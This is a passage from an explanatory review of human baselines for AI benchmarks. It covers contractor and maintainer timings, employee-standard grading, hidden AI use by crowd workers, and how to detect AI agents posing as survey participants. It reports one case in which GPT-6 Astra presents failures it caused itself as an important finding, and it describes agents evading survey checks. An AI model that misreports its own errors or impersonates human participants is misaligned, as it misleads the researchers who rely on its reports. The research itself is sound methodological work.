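The researchers report a correlation of about 0.81 between human and AI scores across tasks, so tasks on which people did badly tended to be hard for AI too. The correlation doesn't show that the two were equally good, because an AI builder that scored exactly half as much as people on every task would have a correlation of 1. The figure also depends heavily on the banking task, where everyone did badly. Without that task, the published scores give a correlation of only about 0.45, and six tasks are too few to conclude much from either number.

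Some low scores may reflect problems with the answer key. The researchers had an AI judge check whether the official answers followed from the policies that builders could see. On the policy-violation task, the judge found that only 28 of 50 did. The judge makes mistakes, but a score of 0.66 on that task may be closer to the highest achievable score than it looks.

Time was one of the least equal conditions. People had about four hours, while the AI builder had three hours and a limited number of steps, though it rarely needed the full three hours. Opus 4.8's median build took 13 minutes, so someone could have run many builds in four hours and submitted the best one, if they could tell which it was.

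People made better use of the simulated client, a language model that revealed details of the job only when asked. They uncovered 83% of the requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for the newer Opus 5. Their median attempt included more than 20 exchanges with the client, spread over the whole job, whereas the AI builder tended to ask its questions first and then build. On the banking task, the person who uncovered 92% of the requirements scored 0.21, and the one who uncovered 46% scored 0.09. But asking questions wasn't enough on its own, since both people uncovered every requirement of the policy-violation task and their scores still differed by 0.23.

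The human lead may already be gone. Opus 5, working in Claude Code, scored 59.1% across the seven tasks on a stricter measure that takes the worst of three builds for each test case. Its ordinary average must be at least that high, so Opus 5 working alone did at least as well as people who had Opus 4.8 to help them. But it had no strict budget in Claude Code, and the same people might well do better with Opus 5 as their assistant. A baseline that includes AI help goes out of date when a better assistant becomes available.

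### Eighty-one minutes for a five-minute job

METR and *AppSci-Bench* both gave people problems they hadn't seen before, but much of the work at an AI lab is changing code that its staff wrote. To see how much this familiarity matters, METR took five recent issues from one of its own code repositories and split one in two, making six tasks. It recorded how long the repository's maintainers took to resolve them and had contractors attempt four of the six.

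The maintainers graded each solution as they would a colleague's work. A grade of 1 means they would accept it as it is, 0.75 means it has only trivial faults, 0.25 means it needs minor changes first, and 0 means it needs a fundamental rewrite.

| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting script that can't find a file | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1 |
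| Correct the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| One half of the divided issue (contractor had a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1 |
| Add simple comments to ten Python files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min | 0.75 |

METR summarises this as contractors taking 5 to 18 times as long. The lower end comes from the only job the contractor didn't complete to an acceptable standard. If METR counted only successes, as it does for its task lengths, the range would be 14 to 19 times.

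The extra time is more consistent than the ratio. On every job, the contractor needed between 64 and 93 minutes more than the maintainer. This looks like a fixed amount of time spent getting to know an unfamiliar project, which would matter much less on an eight-hour job than on a five-minute one. Another small test in the same paper fits this explanation. METR had contractors attempt six problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues from public software projects. Annotators had estimated how long each would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. The four problems estimated at less than 15 minutes took the contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The two estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours, as predicted.

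With so few attempts, the pattern could be a coincidence, and long projects may require deeper knowledge that nobody can pick up in an hour and a half. Even so, it would be a mistake to estimate an insider's time by dividing the length of every task by 5 or 18. METR also designed its main tasks to need little background knowledge, so the gap between contractors and insiders should be smaller on those tasks. A contractor who worked on ten issues in the same repository would presumably do most of the learning only once.

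Overall, METR found that the success rates of the models it tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, were reasonably consistent with contractor times and worse than maintainer times would suggest. For example, the models never completed the job of adding comments in about 30 runs, which is surprising given the maintainer's time of five minutes but not given the contractor's 93.

But contractors and models struggled for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools and methods. Some asked what DVC is (a program for managing data and the steps that process it) or needed a reminder of how bootstrapping works. The models knew all this but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. Contractor time may therefore have predicted AI performance partly by chance. Newer models that handle large codebases better could finish such jobs easily, even if contractors still take just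 as long.

What a result means for an AI lab depends on whose times form the baseline. Suppose an agent can reliably do jobs that take a contractor 80 minutes and a maintainer five. The agent saves 80 minutes of paid work if the lab would otherwise hire a contractor, but only five minutes if a maintainer would otherwise do the job. In the second case, the maintainer still has to check the result, which took 3.5 minutes on average in METR's test, though less for easy jobs. Little of the saving may be left, even when the agent gets everything right the first time.

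Contractors don't know a lab's codebase as well as its own engineers do, so they are a poor substitute for those engineers in estimating how much AI would speed up the lab's research. They are a better substitute when the work is new to everyone, such as building a first model for an unfamiliar dataset. A lab could also narrow the gap by paying contractors to spend a week learning the codebase before the test and giving the agents equivalent notes.

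Contractors were also worse at judging the work. When different maintainers graded the same solutions, their grades had a correlation of 0.88 to 0.91. The correlation for contractors was only 0.5 to 0.6, and they took more than twice as long, at eight minutes per solution. Researchers who hire outsiders to do a task may therefore still need insiders to grade it.

### An employer's standard and a contractor's

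Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, made a similar comparison with its own work. In the first round, summarised in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), six AI models attempted 11 tasks such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Human graders checked the results against a list of what Epoch would expect from an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these expectations on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task.

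Hong and colleagues stress that 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would reject or send back such work from a person. It also doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the job, since the models may have met the easier expectations. In one example close to model building, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment testing other AI models, but it set the limit on their output so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An experienced researcher would probably have noticed the mistake, but an automatic check that the experiment ran and produced a report could have missed it.

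In November, Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On the data centre analysis task, two Claude models produced work that reached the level of a contractor but still fell short of the employee standard.

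This resembles METR's result, except that METR measured what its maintainers did, while Epoch's employee standard describes what an employer expects. Real employees also have work returned for corrections, so their typical first draft might score less than 100%. Epoch could measure the shortfall by having several employees do the tasks without knowing that graders would compare them with AI. The contractor result is harder to generalise because it concerns a single task, and a different contractor might have set a higher or lower standard.

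In the first round, Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping a solved task makes sense in a test of what AI can't yet do, but if researchers remove each task once a model reaches the employee standard, the remaining tasks will always be ones that no model can do, however much of the work AI has taken over.

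## Surveys and audits of who really did the work

Comparisons between people and AI depend on the people doing the work themselves. If a contractor secretly hands the job to a coding agent, the human baseline measures AI performance instead. METR reviewed its recordings for cheating, but in many studies that recruit through platforms, researchers see only the finished answer. Most of the evidence on hidden AI use comes from surveys and short writing tasks, which are very different from building a model. The evidence closest to model building comes from an experiment in which crowd workers wrote Python for up to 35 minutes.

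### How often crowd workers use language models

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave the best-known early estimate. The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words, repeating a task from a 2019 study. The 2019 summaries predated ChatGPT, so they served as examples of human writing. The researchers then had ChatGPT write another 320 summaries and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. It was 99% accurate on summaries held back from training.

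The researchers then ran the classifier on 46 new summaries by 44 workers. It labelled 21 (46%) as AI-written at a cut-off of 50% probability, and 15 (33%) at a cut-off of 98%. The researchers had also logged keystrokes. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human-written. Workers had pasted something into the other 41, often phrases from the original abstract, so pasting alone was weak evidence of AI use.

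A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, found a similar rate of AI use on Prolific, about a third. They then tested ways to reduce it in a study of 720 workers. Estimated AI use was 27.6% with no restrictions, 24.0% when they asked workers directly not to use AI, and about 16% when they also disabled pasting or showed the abstract as an image. Of 31 workers whose logs contained strong evidence of AI use, only 11 admitted it.

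As a side effect of the request, workers who received it kept 6.2% fewer of the abstract's important keywords in the summaries that the classifier labelled as human. This may be because some workers who would have used AI wrote their own, weaker summaries instead.

By 2025, the rate of suspected AI use depended heavily on the platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two platforms and suspected AI use in 8% of responses on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, which has since closed. When they asked another 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they suspected none of them. The request may have helped, but at the earlier 8% rate they would have suspected only about four of the 50, so the difference could easily be chance.

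Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology and related fields. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen responses they believed were AI-written. Among those with more than five years' crowdsourcing experience, the share was 60%, which suggests that less experienced researchers miss some cases. But researchers worried about AI-written responses were probably more likely to take the survey. Nine respondents admitted using AI to fill it in.

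Thirty-one of the 44 researchers had taken precautions. Warnings were the most common (21 researchers), followed by attention checks (19), disabling copy and paste (10) and CAPTCHAs (6). To spot AI use, they relied mainly on writing style and unusually fast completion. Speed may be a poor clue, because the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but it doesn't support screening out only the fastest workers.

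### AI agents that pass as participants

An AI agent can complete and submit a survey without anyone watching, whereas a worker who pastes in a chatbot's answer has at least read the question. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that passed 99.8% of quality checks over 6,000 trials.

Such agents no longer take much engineering. For *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine ready-made agents each take a survey 40 times. They had earlier given the same survey to 3,242 people on Prolific, who were paid £0.75 each. Not counting hardware, three of the agents cost only the electricity to run them on a desktop computer, and eight of the nine cost less per survey than a participant was paid.

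No single check caught all nine agents. Hidden text with instructions that only a program would read caught five of them every time and the other four almost never. Paste logging caught two every time and the others never. Comparing the meaning of free-text answers worked best for telling agents from people, though Rilla and colleagues hadn't tuned the agents to write like people. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026), existing text detectors were little better than chance against agents that kept up a whole invented persona, and combining several clues about behaviour worked better.

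Prolific has published its own detection figures. In *Authenticity checks*, Gordon (2026) tested five agents, which each took a survey 25 times, and 125 people with high approval ratings.

| Check | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's own bot check | 100% | 0% |
| Three visual puzzles | 100% | 29% |
| reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |
| Questions people shouldn't be able to answer | 47% | 31% |
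| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Pairs of questions that test consistency | 30% | 15% |

Prolific sells access to its participants, so it benefits from a perfect score. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that none of 124 people were wrongly flagged, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The other figures depend on where researchers set the cut-off. Gordon used a reCAPTCHA threshold of 0.9, while Rilla and colleagues counted only scores of 0.5 or below as failures. Three of their nine agents passed every time.

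When agents are rare, a weak check removes mostly people. If 10 of 1,000 participants were agents, attention checks at Gordon's rates would catch about three of the agents and exclude about 139 people.

Agents seem to be rare on most platforms, though studies disagree. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), whose lead author works for Prolific, covered 5,200 respondents and ten platforms. It found agents in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in at most 1% on the other platforms, and even the Mechanical Turk cases looked more like old-fashioned bots than language models. But *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) found that between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its AI tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Different tests may explain part of the disagreement.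 Careless people may also fail AI tests more often online than with a researcher in the room.

These rates come from surveys that pay very little, so they may not apply to coding work. A four-hour coding job at $40 an hour pays $160, which gives workers a much stronger incentive to let an agent do it. Coding agents are also better suited to this work than to making up a believable personal history for a survey.

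The person doing the work may not be the one the researchers hired. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker accounts. Some apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little English. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, says the company verifies identity documents and refunds twice the cost of any response from a detected agent. An identity check at sign-up confirms who opened the account, but someone else could still do the work.

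### Which safeguards work for a four-hour coding task

Attention checks have little use in a coding task. They catch people who click through without reading, but somebody who submits a working classifier has either read the task or used a tool to complete it. Researchers could instead hide an instruction in the task page, such as a request to give one variable an odd name. This would catch a worker who copies the whole page into a chatbot without noticing the instruction, but not one who types a summary or sends a screenshot. It could also wrongly flag blind participants, because some screen readers read hidden text aloud.

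Typing logs are easy to collect and give better evidence. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who had copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, as well as anyone who had pasted an answer to every open question. One participant had pasted and then deleted "Ask ChatGPT", the text of a button in the chatbot's window. But checking for pastes misses people who retype an answer. Few would bother in a five-minute survey, but more might in a coding study, where a solution that takes an hour to work out may take only minutes to retype. The method also wrongly flags programmers who paste from documentation, their own old projects or an editor they prefer. Researchers running a coding study should therefore look into a paste before deciding whether to exclude the participant.

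Screen recording has had the best results so far, and they come from the study closest to model building. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) paid crowd workers to write Python with an unfamiliar library, with or without an AI assistant. In the first pilot, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI did so anyway. Stricter warnings in the next pilot only reduced this to about 25%. The researchers then moved to another platform and added screen recording, and in two pilots of 20 people each they saw nobody break the rule. Either change could explain the improvement.

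A screen recording misses anything done on a phone or a second computer. Recording 12 workers would also produce 48 hours of video. Researchers can avoid watching most of it by using the typing log to find large pastes and sudden blocks of finished code, then watching only those parts. Few people would be wrongly excluded, because the evidence would be plainly visible on the screen, but some good candidates may refuse to be recorded.

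A locked environment prevents some AI use instead of detecting it. The worker connects to a remote computer that has the data and documentation but no general internet access. Xu and Malkin tried a mild version on Mechanical Turk by disabling copy and paste. Typing data was missing for 13.7% of participants, which suggests that they had tampered with the page, and 29.4% of responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Xu and Malkin estimate that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI. A remote computer is harder to tamper with than a web page, but it can't stop someone from reading code off a phone. It also disadvantages people who have slow connections or rely on their own editor or accessibility software.

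Researchers can also interview workers about the code they submitted. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest who this would catch, because all participants took a quiz on the library afterwards without AI. The four who had only let the assistant write the code averaged 39%. Two others had let it write the code but then asked it questions until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. An interview would probably expose most people in the first group but miss those in the second.

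Asking workers to explain their code would also fail some honest ones. The group without AI scored 4.15 points higher on a 27-point quiz. If scores in both groups followed a bell curve, a random person from the group without AI would outscore a random person from the AI group only about 70% of the time. People who are nervous or working in a second language may explain their own code badly. A fairer check would ask workers to make a small change to the code while sharing their screen. Fifteen minutes would add little to a four-hour job, and the check also helps show whether the person who took the job is the one who did it.

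For this kind of task, a typing log, a screen recording and a short interview are all practical, and together they would catch most careless cheating. A locked computer makes sense mainly when the study already restricts internet access. None of these would stop a determined worker with a second computer. If that risk is unacceptable, participants need to work in a supervised room, which limits recruitment to people who live nearby. Any detection method may also stop working quickly. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that models could solve some tests that psychologists had proposed only a year earlier.

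### What exclusions cost

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) shows how much discarding answers can raise the cost of a human baseline. Participants read Reddit comments and decided whether "they" meant a group, anyone in general or one particular person. Hartmann paid 41 Prolific workers who listed English language as a skill but discarded the answers of 23, which raised the cost of 100 usable answers from $40.98 to $93.33. Answers from seven local students with good results in linguistics cost $68.75 per 100. The students were right 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the crowd workers, but with so few students the difference could be due to chance.

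Hartmann concludes that the students cost less per usable answer, but the comparison applies exclusion rules only to the crowd workers. The same rules would have removed five of the seven students and raised the students' cost per usable answer to about $241. The published scores imply that those five averaged at least 76%, so the rules would have excluded students who did better than the typical crowd worker.

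Hartmann first removed anyone who scored below chance on a few questions that required looking up the original discussion, then kept only the more accurate half of the rest. About eight of the 48 crowd workers and students failed the first step, so most exclusions resulted from Hartmann's decision to keep half rather than careless work. If all eight had been crowd workers and nobody else had been removed, 100 usable answers would have cost about $51.

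Keeping the best half may suit a researcher who wants to imitate careful hiring, but in a baseline for model building it would raise the human score without showing what hired people typically achieve. Excluding people only for breaking the rules on AI is easier to defend, but it still raises the cost of each usable attempt. If a quarter of the workers on a $160 job break the rules, that cost is about $213. At the rate Xu and Malkin found on Mechanical Turk, it would be about $980. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* found that platforms with their own participant panels charged more but were the most economical once researchers had removed poor responses.

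These exclusions can themselves bias the score. If mostly the workers who got stuck turn to AI, removing them leaves the stronger workers and makes the baseline too high. This is another reason to publish the baseline both with and without the excluded workers.

### Whether to ban AI or allow it

A ban on AI is difficult to enforce, and it also changes who takes part. METR (2026) paid 57 experienced developers $50 an hour to work on their own open-source projects, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. More developers than in an earlier study refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR thinks the lower pay contributed, since the earlier study had paid $150 an hour.

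METR's results leaned towards AI making people faster. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. But METR considers the results unreliable because the developers and tasks most likely to benefit from AI were often missing. A study with a fixed task would stop people from choosing their tasks, but it would still lose people who refuse to work without AI.

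The best argument for banning AI assistance is that an unassisted baseline measures what people can do by themselves, so researchers can compare this year's agents and next year's against the same human score. An AI-assisted baseline goes out of date when the assistant does. If people use the same model as the agent, as they did in *AppSci-Bench*, both may also fail at the same things, and researchers can't tell how people would have done without that model's mistakes.

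The best argument for allowing AI is that people now work with it, as some of the freelancers in the Carnegie Mellon and Stanford trial did. A client who hires a freelancer today will probably get work done with AI, so the client needs to know what the person adds before paying for one. Comparing a freelancer who uses AI with the agent alone shows this. Researchers also don't have to enforce a ban. But people differ in how well they use AI, so researchers should give everyone the same assistant.

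Most respondents in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey wanted to decide case by case whether crowd workers could use AI. About half described situations where workers could use it for part of a task, such as polishing grammar, and another third accepted it in studies of AI use itself. Only 11.7% said it was never acceptable.

Testing one group of people with AI and another without it answers more questions than testing either group alone. In a hypothetical example, 50% of people succeed without AI, 75% succeed with it, and the agent succeeds 60% of the time alone. The agent would beat people by 10 points in a study with only the unassisted group and lose by 15 in a study with only the assisted group. With both groups, a reader can see that AI raises people's success rate by 25 points and that adding a person raises the agent's by 15.

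The assisted group's results also help estimate how much hidden AI use could inflate the human baseline. If a quarter of the unassisted group secretly used AI and did as well as the assisted group, the unassisted group's measured score would be about 56% instead of 50%. The agent's lead would shrink from 10 points to less than 4.

The main objection is cost. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 75%, a study needs about 55 people in each group, or $17,600 in pay at $160 each. Recording a score instead of a pass or fail can greatly reduce the number of people needed. Shen and Tamkin detected a difference in quiz scores with 26 people per group. A team that can afford only a dozen people should probably choose one group, based on whether it wants to measure AI progress or advise someone on whom to hire.

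A team that runs both groups should tell applicants that they may end up in either one, and assign them at random only after they accept. Some will still leave when they learn they can't use AI. The team should count departures separately for each group, because a difference in results between the groups could come from who stayed.

### Pay, recording and ethics review

Researchers often punish workers they suspect of using AI. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had seen AI-written answers, 17 had rejected submissions and seven had withheld payment. The signs they relied on can be wrong, and a rejection can disqualify a worker from future jobs. Xu and Malkin accepted only people with an approval rate above 98%, so two rejections in 100 tasks would exclude a worker. Xu and Malkin paid everyone regardless of suspicion, which is fairer and makes people less afraid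 to admit that they used AI.

The amount of pay affects who applies and possibly how honestly they work. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat $150 for a session that averaged just under an hour, ten times the hourly rate in Xu and Malkin's surveys. That may have helped people follow the rules on the second platform, though nobody tested it. A flat fee still rewards finishing early, which gives workers a reason to use AI. Paying for the full time allowed, plus a bonus for quality, would discourage METR's contractors from giving up, and it makes sense here too.

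Recording requires consent, and some people will have good reasons to refuse. A freelancer's screen may show private messages or another client's code, which a confidentiality agreement may forbid recording. Xu and Malkin told participants in advance that they would log typing, clicks, mouse movements and IP addresses. Researchers running a coding study should also disclose what they will record. Having participants work on a separate remote computer would let researchers record the task without capturing the rest of the participant's screen. Researchers should also report how many applicants withdrew after reading the recording terms.

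Ethical concerns can change the sample before anyone applies. Hartmann began with local students partly to avoid the ethical problems of crowd work, but nearly all of them were non-native speakers of English, so Hartmann then recruited native speakers on Prolific to cover both groups. The study had no ethics committee review, which Swiss law didn't require for this kind of research, whereas a university board approved Xu and Malkin's procedures. If a board insists that people can refuse recording and still take part, researchers could put those who refuse in the AI-assisted group, but then assignment would no longer be random. It would be better to assign them at random and offer them a supervised session without recording.
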